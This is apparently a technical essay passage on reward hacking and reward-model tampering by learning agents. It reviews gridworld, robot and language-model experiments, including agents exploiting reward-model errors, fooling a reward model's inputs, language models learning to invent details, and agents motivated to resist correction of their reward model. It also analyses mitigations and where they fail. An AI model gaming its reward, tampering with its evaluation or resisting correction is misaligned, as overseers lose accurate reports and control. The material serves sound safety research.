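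This baseline is the closest test so far of current-RF optimization with approximate queries. The frozen model replaces R(s; θ₁), and the agent cannot change it. The main difference is that this agent learns from experience which actions are good, while the agent in the proofs searches over imagined plans. The researchers had to freeze the model because a model that kept learning without a check would have fitted the exploit's rewards, like the model with contaminated labels in the switch example.

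The agents with a frozen reward model matched the oracle on the intended goal in five of the seven tasks: Box Moving, Rocks and Diamonds, Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah. Opryshko and colleagues call this perhaps surprising. Rocks and Diamonds is the most informative case because its exploit changes the reward function itself, as in the switch example. The safe version has no switch, so the reward model's training data didn't include one, and under the worst-case theorems the model could have assigned almost any reward to the states around the switch. In practice, its errors there were too small to matter. The +10 for rocks had no effect because the agent never learned from it.

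The results were worse in Absent Supervisor. The agents' true performance fell far below the oracle's, and 9 of the 10 runs ended below the oracle's worst run. In the safe version a supervisor is always present, so the reward model had no examples of unsupervised episodes, which make up half of the full task. The observed return was also low, whereas an agent that took advantage of the supervisor's absence should have collected more observed reward. The explanation in the supplement, that the model did not capture the true reward, is therefore more natural than the main text's description of the result as reward hacking. The agents seem to have followed the model's errors about states missing from the training data.

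MCVL stayed at the oracle's level in this task, which Opryshko and colleagues attribute to the check. Continued learning may also have helped. Unlike the frozen model, MCVL's reward model could correct its predictions for unsupervised episodes by learning from ordinary steps that give the same reward whether or not a supervisor is present. The experiment does not separate these two advantages.

In Ant, the agents with a frozen model matched the oracle's mean true performance, but that average hides a failure. They collected about 2.7 times as much observed reward as MCVL, even though they had stopped learning from observed rewards. The model's predictions rose with observed reward and not with true performance. A likely explanation is that the model overrated violent running because it was fitted to random movements, and that violent running also sets off the sensor bonus. If so, the agents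 triggered the faulty sensor as a side effect of seeking states the model overrated, rather than to obtain the bonus.

In one Ant run, the policy drove the predicted return far above any achievable return while true performance collapsed. Almost all of that predicted return must have been accumulated prediction error. The researchers found no significant effect on the mean, which a single run hardly changes. For a safety guarantee, though, the single run matters more than the mean, and 1 failure in 10 runs is compatible with a true failure rate from under 1% to about 45%. Three of the frozen model's runs in Ant and three in HalfCheetah ended below the oracle's worst run, compared with two and one for MCVL.

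The detailed results for this baseline are in the paper's supplement, which the journal says was not necessarily peer-reviewed.

### When the states themselves mislead the model

Tomato Watering was the other task in which the frozen model failed. The observed return rose well above what real watering could produce, while true performance dropped. The reward model may judge watered tomatoes correctly, but the bucket changes what the agent sees, so the tomatoes look watered and the model gives a high reward. This is tampering with the reward function's inputs, which the guarantee for current-RF agents does not cover.

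MCVL would fail in the same way if it simulated its copies with the agent's own view of the world. The copy that goes to the bucket would appear to have watered everything and would get the higher score. So the researchers gave MCVL a non-delusional transition model, which predicts the true state of the tomatoes whatever the agent sees. They compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where their body is. MCVL then avoided the bucket, but its success depended on the knowledge the researchers had supplied. The agents with the frozen reward model had no such help, so Opryshko and colleagues say that the two results can't be compared fairly.

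Two variations on Absent Supervisor show that small changes can disturb a learned model. The first raised the number of supervisors from 1 to 10. This changes what the agent sees but not the rules, yet MCVL detected harmful transitions less consistently. The networks receive the grid as a list of zeros and ones showing what occupies each cell. When 10 supervisors disappear, more of these inputs change at once than when one does, which takes the network further from its training data. The researchers found that the network's predicted rewards then deviated significantly from the correct ones.

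The other variation removed two walls after the initial training. This opened a shorter path around the punishment cell, though crossing the cell was still faster. MCVL could learn the better path, but it again rejected harmful transitions less reliably. Both variations left the exploit unchanged and only increased the distance from the training data.

Errors in predicted states played almost no part in these results, because the researchers scored the copies with the environment's true dynamics in every task but one. The exception was a version of Box Moving that predicted states with a small network trained on 50 episodes of random behaviour, and MCVL still matched the oracle there. Both copies are scored in the same simulation, so the simulation only has to be accurate enough to rank them correctly. It is an open question whether this would also work in an environment as complicated as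 Ant.

The paper reports several other limits. The check made training on the robot tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. If the initial reward model already rewards an undesirable behaviour, as it would if it had learned to reward the targets in CoastRunners, the check does not stop the agent from pursuing it. A badly calibrated initial model can even entrench its preferences, just as a TI-considering agent protects its errors. When the simulations were too short, an exploit with an immediate reward could score higher than intended behaviour that first had to pass through several low-reward states. In Rocks and Diamonds, the researchers had to start every simulation from the beginning of the episode, because once a rock was in the goal area no policy could remove it and all comparisons gave the same result.

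### How this differs from the test with exact queries

In the 2019 demonstration by Everitt and colleagues, the agent could read its reward rule directly from the board, so the experiment tested only the incentive to tamper. The frozen-model experiments test the incentive and the approximation together. In Absent Supervisor and the failed Ant run, the reward model was wrong about certain states, and the agents could not have gained anything by changing the reward function.

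Everitt and colleagues expected that most model-based algorithms would be fairly easy to convert to current-RF optimization, and that model-free ones might be harder. Using a frozen reward model is a simple way to convert a model-free learner, because designers only have to replace the observed rewards with the model's predictions. But unlike the 2019 agent, an agent with a frozen model does not respond when the rule changes, so designers have to replace the model to correct it.

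### Optimizing language models against a fixed reward model

The robot and gridworld experiments used small networks and one planted exploit per task. Language model experiments provide much more data on what happens when training optimizes heavily against a fixed reward model with no deliberately planted exploit.

The standard experiment comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and measured the gold score. For the optimization, they used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the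 one that the proxy scores highest.

In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising, which they call overoptimization. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The gold scores fit

best-of-n: d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The other curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000, where it still held. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores declined more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

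Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, as in the simplest case of the optimizer's curse, and gold scores were also normally distributed, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected gold score. Noise would make optimization less effective but would never make the expected result worse, so it cannot explain the decline under these assumptions. They attribute the decline mainly to answers outside the proxy's training distribution, the failure that the theorems about poorly covered states describe. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

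Newer experiments use stronger gold models and look more closely at what the optimized models do. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps, with a KL penalty. With proxy and gold scores on the same scale, the gold score failed to match 41% to 66% of the proxy's increase, depending on the combination of language model and proxy. In one run, the unmatched share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end. The gold score stopped improving but barely fell, which the paper attributes to the KL penalty.

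Their study also offers evidence on whether optimization favours errors as such. The researchers asked the models about 300 studies, towns, companies and other things that don't exist. One proxy gave higher scores to confident details, and models trained against it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. The other proxy gave higher scores to answers that explained how to look something up, and models trained against it invented details in only 17% and 30% of cases. However, they also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

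Both proxies also erred by giving about the same score to answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion as to answers that didn't, although the gold models scored the agreeing answers much lower. Yet training did not consistently increase this agreement. The proxies scored agreeing answers too high, but no higher than the others, so agreeing more would not have raised the models' reward. This fits the earlier argument that optimization favors high scores, regardless of how much of a score is error.

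More training data made the proxies harder to exploit. When Wang and colleagues picked the best of 64 answers, the unmatched share fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. But the benefits may grow slowly as data increases. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. It measured the highest gold score reached with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99% of the variation in this score, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, would raise the gain by only 40%. The data hardly distinguish this formula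 from one with log M, which would allow somewhat faster growth.

Periodically retraining the reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updates made a proxy that predicted only scores agree with an expert model again, but reinforcement learning over-optimized the proxy within 200 steps in every round.

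### The combination that nobody tested

In the language-model experiments, the model can only write text for a fixed scorer and cannot access the scorer's weights or program, so the results concern gaming the scorer, not tampering with it. Gao and colleagues say that their models were not capable enough to actively manipulate the proxy, and that their curves may not hold for models that are.

The MCVL tasks include tampering, but none has an agent that searches a large set of imagined plans for the highest score, where overestimated states should matter most. None lets the agent block a correction of its reward model. The supervisors and the walls changed the size of the errors indirectly, but no experiment increased the error in known steps to find the point at which tampering begins.

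A gridworld version of the switch example would be enough to test whether a planner starts to cross the switch at the thresholds calculated earlier. It could also measure how often a network trained without any examples of a lowered lever makes an error that large, a rate that can't be calculated.

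## Methods that limit the harm from reward-model errors

Designers can rarely tell in advance how often a trained network will overrate a state it has never seen, but they can limit what such an error costs. They can have the agent score unfamiliar states low, keep its behaviour close to behaviour they trust, or check the reward model in the states the planner wants to reach. They can combine any of these with a restriction on the model's inputs or with decoupled approval, which address other failures. (Calculations that the text does not credit to a source are again derivations added here.)

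### Planning with a lower bound

Suppose the agent scores states with a function L that never exceeds the exact reward, so that L(s) ≤ R(s; θₜ) for every state s. Let J_L(π) be the expected sum of L along a plan π, and let Gap(π) be the expected sum of R − L along it. The agent picks the plan π̂ with the highest J_L. For any other plan π,

J(π̂) ≥ J_L(π̂) ≥ J_L(π) = J(π) − Gap(π).

The first inequality holds because L never exceeds the exact reward, and the second because π̂ scores highest under L. The agent's exact reward is therefore lower than the best plan's by at most the gap between the exact reward and L along the best plan.

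This bound doesn't depend on how far L understates the reward along tampering plans, whether by 1 or by 1,000, as long as L is low enough there. The uniform-error bound required accuracy in every state, whereas this one requires it only along some good plan, and training data usually cover ordinary work well.

For the best plan without tampering, N, and any plan with tampering, T, the difference in score is

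J_L(N) − J_L(T) = [J(N) − J(T)] + Gap(T) − Gap(N).

In the switch example, suppose the training data cover only states in which nobody has used the switch, and L is exact in those states. No reward is negative, so designers can safely set L to 0 in every unseen state. The direct route scores 15. The detour scores 0, because the lever stays down from step 2 onwards and every later state is unseen. Standing on the switch also scores 0. The agent takes the direct route and loses nothing, because L is exact along it.

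Caution also prevents tampering in the cases where tampering previously didn't reduce the agent's reward. If the agent can deliver the diamond and then walk back to the switch, it stays away because each step with the lever down now reduces its reward by 1. It also stays away in the layout where the route over the switch lets the diamond earn reward for 16 steps, although that route scores higher under the exact reward function.

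This method also makes the agent ignore good plans that pass through unfamiliar states. For example, delivering the diamond to a nearer goal area might earn 18, but if no training example shows that area, the agent would score the plan at 0 and choose a plan that earns 15. If the data don't cover any good plan, every plan scores 0 and the agent may do anything, including standing on the switch.

Caution can also strengthen the motive to resist correction. Suppose a TI-considering agent learns that the designers are about to add examples of the nearer goal area. It foresees that it would then deliver the diamond there, which scores 0 instead of 15 under its present reward function. Accepting the data would therefore lose it 15 under that function, compared with the 4 it lost in the earlier example by giving up an overrated switch.

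The premise that L is a lower bound is easy to violate by accident. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the example gives the agent −1 for each step until delivery and 0 afterwards. This changes no preference between plans, and the direct route now returns −5, but 0 is no longer a lower bound for unseen states. An agent that still assigns them 0 scores a walk to the switch at −1, because only the first step has a negative reward, and after that step it has no reason to deliver the diamond. Assigning −1 to unseen states restores the guarantee.

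Designers also need a rule for what counts as unseen. A list of visited states works in a small grid, but camera images almost never repeat exactly. If the rule treats an image with the lever down as familiar because it differs from an ordinary one in only a few pixels, L may be too high for that image, when it should be low.

### Lower bounds estimated from data

Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try actions for itself, has the most developed theory of such bounds. Jin, Yang and Wang (*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, 2020) divide a learned policy's loss much as the proof of the 2Hε bound does. The error along the chosen policy is the hardest part to control, because the same data determine both the errors and the choice of policy. Jin, Yang and Wang call this dependence spurious correlation, and it is closely related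 to the optimizer's curse.

Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each reward estimate can keep an agent from choosing an action only because its reward was overestimated. Suppose one action has a mean reward of 1 and appears 10,000 times in the data, while 1,000 others have a mean reward of 0 and appear once each, all with noise of standard deviation 1. The highest of the 1,000 single observations averages about 3.2, so an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate chooses one with a mean reward of 0. Subtracting five standard errors from each estimate lowers the good action to about 0.95 and the highest of the others to about −1.8, so the agent picks the good action. The chance that all 1,001 penalties are larger than the errors in their estimates is more than 99.9%.

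Jin and colleagues extend this to whole episodes by working backwards from the last step and subtracting a penalty Γ at each one. Γ covers errors in the predicted next state as well as in the reward. If, with probability at least 1 − ξ, Γ is at least as large as the estimation error in every state and for every action, then with the same probability the loss is at most

2 × (expected sum of Γ along the best policy).

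The factor of 2 arises because an estimate may already be too low by Γ before the method subtracts another Γ. They also prove that when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no method can do better by more than factors that depend on the number of features and the episode length. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the penalty for a pair is proportional to 1/√(1 + n), where n is the number of times that pair appears in the data.

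The theorem does not require the data to cover everything, but it assumes that the recorded rewards come from the reward function the agent will be judged by. A log of rewards issued after tampering violates this assumption. If the log contains thousands of diamonds delivered with the lever down, it leaves little uncertainty about those states, so the penalty on them is small and the estimate stays near the doubled reward.

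### When several models agree on the same error

Nobody has a proven penalty of this kind for neural networks, so designers often train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of error. If each of five models had an independent 1% chance of badly overrating the switch, all five would do so once in 10 billion cases. But models trained on the same data share its gaps, so their errors aren't independent. Suppose they all overrate the switch by about 1, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. The mean minus three standard deviations is then 0.85, so standing on the switch for 19 steps scores 16.2 and still beats the direct route. Models that all learned from the contaminated log would also agree with each other.

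Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, adds a second source of doubt, the disagreement between human annotators. The method divides the average estimated value μ of an action by a factor that grows with both kinds of disagreement:

score = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)),

where σ_m is the standard deviation across five value estimates and σ_h that across three annotators. With the paper's settings (λ = 2, α = β = 0.5), the divisor is 1 + σ_m + σ_h. If the method discounted single rewards in this way, an agent whose model gives the switch a reward of 1 would avoid it once the two standard deviations added up to more than about 0.27.

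The score is a discount, not a lower bound, so a positive estimate stays positive however much the models disagree. When estimates are negative, the formula makes an uncertain loss look smaller than a certain one, because dividing −4 by 2 gives −2. The paper's results about the score assume that μ is not negative.

In the experiments, an agent crossed a grid towards a goal worth +10, past traps that gave a reward of +4 but counted against the true objective. On the largest grid, over the last 100 episodes, a standard learner visited traps 4,290 times and the discounting agent 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. Three more conservative learners did no better than the standard one. On the smallest grid, the full method cut trap visits from 16.2 to about 0. When it did not measure disagreement between annotators, it still made 4 visits, which Singha attributes to "spurious agreement" between the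 value estimates. When it measured disagreement between both annotators and value estimates but did not apply discounting, it made 13.5 visits.

These figures need considerable caution. Another table in the same paper gives 10 visits, not 274, for what appears to be the same measurement on the largest grid. The agent's mean reward on that grid was 1.23, although walking straight to the goal would earn about 8. On the smallest grid, its true return was −4.0, which is what an agent gets for taking all 40 steps at −0.1 each without reaching the goal. But its observed return of 9.1 suggests that it did reach the goal.

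More importantly, the experiment is set up so that disagreement between annotators marks the traps. The annotators are simulated, and one of them is programmed to be five times as noisy in traps as elsewhere. Real annotators who all fell for the same trap would agree with one another, so disagreement would not reveal the trap.

### Choosing at random among the better trusted plans

Designers who don't know where the reward model errs can limit how far the agent departs from behaviour with a known track record. The simplest version is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The designers supply a base policy they trust, such as an imitation of careful human workers. The agent ranks the base policy's plans by the reward model's score and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighting each plan by how often the base policy would choose it.

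No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. For any quantity c that is never negative,

E[c under the quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) × E[c under the base policy].

If c is the size of the model's error along a plan, the inequality bounds the expected error. If c is 1 for plans that tamper and 0 for others, it bounds the probability of tampering. Neither use requires knowing which states the model scores incorrectly.

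Suppose in the switch example the base policy takes the direct route in 20% of episodes, stands on the switch in one of every 10,000, and otherwise delivers the diamond more slowly. The model still overrates standing on the switch, scoring it at 19. With q = 0.1, the agent stands on the switch in 0.1% of episodes and takes the direct route in the rest, so its expected exact return is 14.985. With q = 0.01, it stands on the switch in 1% of episodes, and its expected exact return is 14.85. With q = 0.0001, it always stands on the switch, and its exact return is 0.

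How much performance the agent gives up depends on how good the base policy already is. If the base policy takes the direct route only 1% of the time, an agent with q = 0.1 takes that route in about a tenth of episodes and slower ones in the rest. To take the direct route almost always, the agent would need a q of about 0.01, which makes the bound ten times weaker. The agent also can't choose plans that the base policy never chooses, however good they are.

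The agent must also make its random choice once, over whole plans. If it instead picks from the better half of the base policy's actions at each of 20 steps, each step can double an action's probability, and the whole sequence can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. Best-of-n sampling similarly makes no output more than n times as likely, but n went up to 60,000 in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, so an output could still become up to 60,000 times as likely.

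### Penalizing unfamiliar states

Most designers use a penalty instead of a fixed limit. According to *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), such a penalty works only if the reward model correlates with the true reward in the states and actions that a base policy visits. For example, speed is a reasonable proxy in normal traffic because higher average speed goes with shorter commutes there. The two rewards may differ by any amount in states the base policy rarely or never reaches. The paper defines reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy earns.

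The usual penalty for language models compares the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare occupancy measures, the shares of time that two policies spend in each state-action pair, because a small change in actions can lead to very different states. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which is the sum of (new share)² / (base share), minus 1.

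As the base policy visits a state less often, √χ² can grow much faster than the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. Standing on the switch takes up 95% of an episode. If the base policy spends one step in 10,000 there, √χ² is about 95 and the KL divergence is about 9. If it spends one step in 100 million there, √χ² rises to about 9,500 and the KL divergence only to about 17.

This bears on the objection of Kwa and colleagues that a KL penalty can fail when a reward model has heavy-tailed errors. The shift in probability that gave a KL divergence of only 0.006 in the earlier example gives a √χ² of about 1. In general, a new policy can raise the average error by at most

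(standard deviation of the error under the base policy) × √χ².

A penalty on √χ² with a large enough weight therefore outweighs anything the agent could gain from errors, if this standard deviation is finite. For the heaviest tails it is infinite, so this penalty can fail too.

The occupancy penalty let agents outperform the base policy on the true reward in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language-model training. In some of these environments, penalties on action probabilities were hard to tune to prevent hacking while still allowing a real improvement.

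Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train the agent against the worst true reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy. Rescale both rewards so that under the base policy they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true reward is then r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If the new policy earns an average proxy reward of e, its true improvement over the base policy is at least

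r × e − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − e²).

The second term is the most the remainder can subtract. For e above 0, the bound is positive only if e²/χ², the share of the agent's departure from the base policy that goes into raising the proxy, exceeds 1 − r². That threshold is 19% when r = 0.9 and 84% when r = 0.4. Designers can't measure r without the true reward, so Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. They chose r = 0.9 for glucose control and r = 0.4 for language-model training.

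The bound applies only to policies that stay within the states the base policy visits. In other states the worst-case reward has no lower limit, which amounts to setting L to minus infinity there. In practice, another network has to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state than the base policy does, and that network also makes errors. In the original implementation of the occupancy penalty, this network was undertrained, and agents still reached states the base policy never visited. Training it longer considerably reduced these visits. In the pandemic and glucose tasks the network detected no such visits, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed them.

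Agents trained with the method had better worst-case returns than those trained with the original penalty. In the language-model task, an ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy and had a lower worst-case return than the method.

### When no penalty weight works

A penalty has to be strong enough to make hacking unattractive and weak enough to let the agent improve. Let F be the trusted policy, O the best honest one and H the hacking one. Let J be their scores before the penalty and D the divergence of O and H from F. A weight λ ranks O first only if

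λ < (J_O − J_F) / D_O and λ(D_H − D_O) > J_H − J_O.

When hacking scores higher than honest work, such a weight exists only if

D_H / D_O > (J_H − J_F) / (J_O − J_F).

Suppose the trusted policy in the switch example delivers the diamond slowly and earns 10. A standard agent scores the detour at 26, so the penalty can make it choose the direct route only if hacking lies more than 3.2 times as far from the trusted policy as the direct route does. For a current-RF agent whose model scores standing on the switch at 19, hacking need only be more than 1.8 times as far. Scoring plans with the current reward function thus lets the penalty work with a smaller gap in distance, even when the model is wrong.

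Opryshko and colleagues checked this condition in their four gridworlds. For each of 10 training runs, they compared a frozen safe policy, a policy trained on the observed reward and one trained on the true reward. The table gives the share of runs in which any positive weight ranked the true-reward policy above the other two.

| How the policies pick actions | Penalty | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
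|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, favouring higher values | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| At random, favouring higher values | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Highest value, with 5% random actions | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Highest value, with 5% random actions | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, the task closest to the switch example, no weight worked, because the best policy differs too much from the safe one relative to the reward the exploit yields. Even where some weight works in every run, it may differ between runs, and designers would have to find it without seeing the true reward.

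The test is somewhat harsh on the penalty, though, because it uses the observed return, in which pushing rocks earns +10, rather than the score of a frozen reward model that never learned about the switch. It also checks whether the very best policy can win, but a strong penalty may still produce a policy that improves modestly on the safe one without hacking. The accept-or-reject rule that Opryshko and colleagues favour needs no trusted policy, but it needs initial data free of exploits.

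### Asking about the states the planner wants to reach

A planner that searches for high predicted reward is good at finding states that the reward model overrates, so designers can use one to find these errors before the agent acts. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy and colleagues (2020) use a learned simulator to generate imagined behaviour, which a person then rates. They generate behaviour that has high or low predicted reward, that several reward models disagree on, or that is unlike anything seen so far. The person can thus label dangerous states that no agent has entered. In a follow-up, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz and colleagues (2022) used human contractors and a first-person 3D task, and reported about a tenth as much unsafe behaviour as with standard reinforcement learning.

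Repeated correction converges if the world has finitely many states and the person always answers correctly. In each round, the planner finds the plan with the highest score under the reward model, the person rates every unchecked state in that plan, and the designers correct only those states' values. Each round either checks at least one new state or produces a plan whose states have all been checked, which ends the process. There are therefore at most as many rounds as there are states.

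The final plan π̂ has a correct score, so J(π̂) = Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*), and the loss is at most

J(π*) − Ĵ(π*),

the net amount by which the model still underrates the best plan. In the switch example, the planner first proposes to stand on the switch. The person rates that at 0, and the next plan is the direct route. But if the model gives a delivered diamond −3, the planner proposes leaving it outside. Every state on that plan checks out, and the process stops with a loss of 15. Asking about plans with low scores as well is a protection against this.

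If designers also have an upper bound U on the reward, they can measure how much is left to gain from more questions. The agent acts on the best plan under L, and they ask about the best plan under U. Its loss is never more than

(highest score under U) − (highest score under L),

and both numbers can be computed without the exact reward function. Suppose only the states from the switch onwards are unseen, and no state is worth more than 1. The best plan under U scores 19 and the best under L 15, so before anyone has asked a question the designers know that the agent loses at most 4.

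Neural networks complicate this, because training on one answer also changes the values of other states. Correcting the estimate for the switch may raise the estimate for the square next to it. The number of rounds can also be very large when many distinct things can be overrated, such as a chatbot's many styles of answering. In the earlier experiment, a language model over-optimized its proxy again after every update, which suggests that a few rounds may not be enough.

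### When the person answering is also wrong

If the person errs too, the procedure still stops, but at a plan whose score depends on the person's ratings. The loss bound then has a second term, the amount by which the person overrates the states on the final plan. Selection increases this term, as it did the model's errors, because the planner keeps proposing new states until one passes the check. If the model overrates 100 states enough to beat the direct route and the person has an independent 1% chance of missing each error, the chance that the person misses at least one is 63%, the same as in the example with 100 ways to tamper.

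If three people rate each outcome and the majority decides, the error rate falls to about 3%, assuming they err independently. Often they will make the same mistake instead. In the Tomato Watering task, anyone who rates what the agent sees at the bucket will rate it highly, so adding a second and third person won't correct the error. Showing them the true state of the tomatoes would require the kind of simulator that the researchers had to supply to MCVL.

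If designers have an accurate evaluation that is too slow or expensive to run on every state, such as the original reward program or a careful expert review, they can run it only on the states the planner proposes. This is better than asking the same hurried annotator a question repeatedly, which removes only the errors that vary from one answer to the next.
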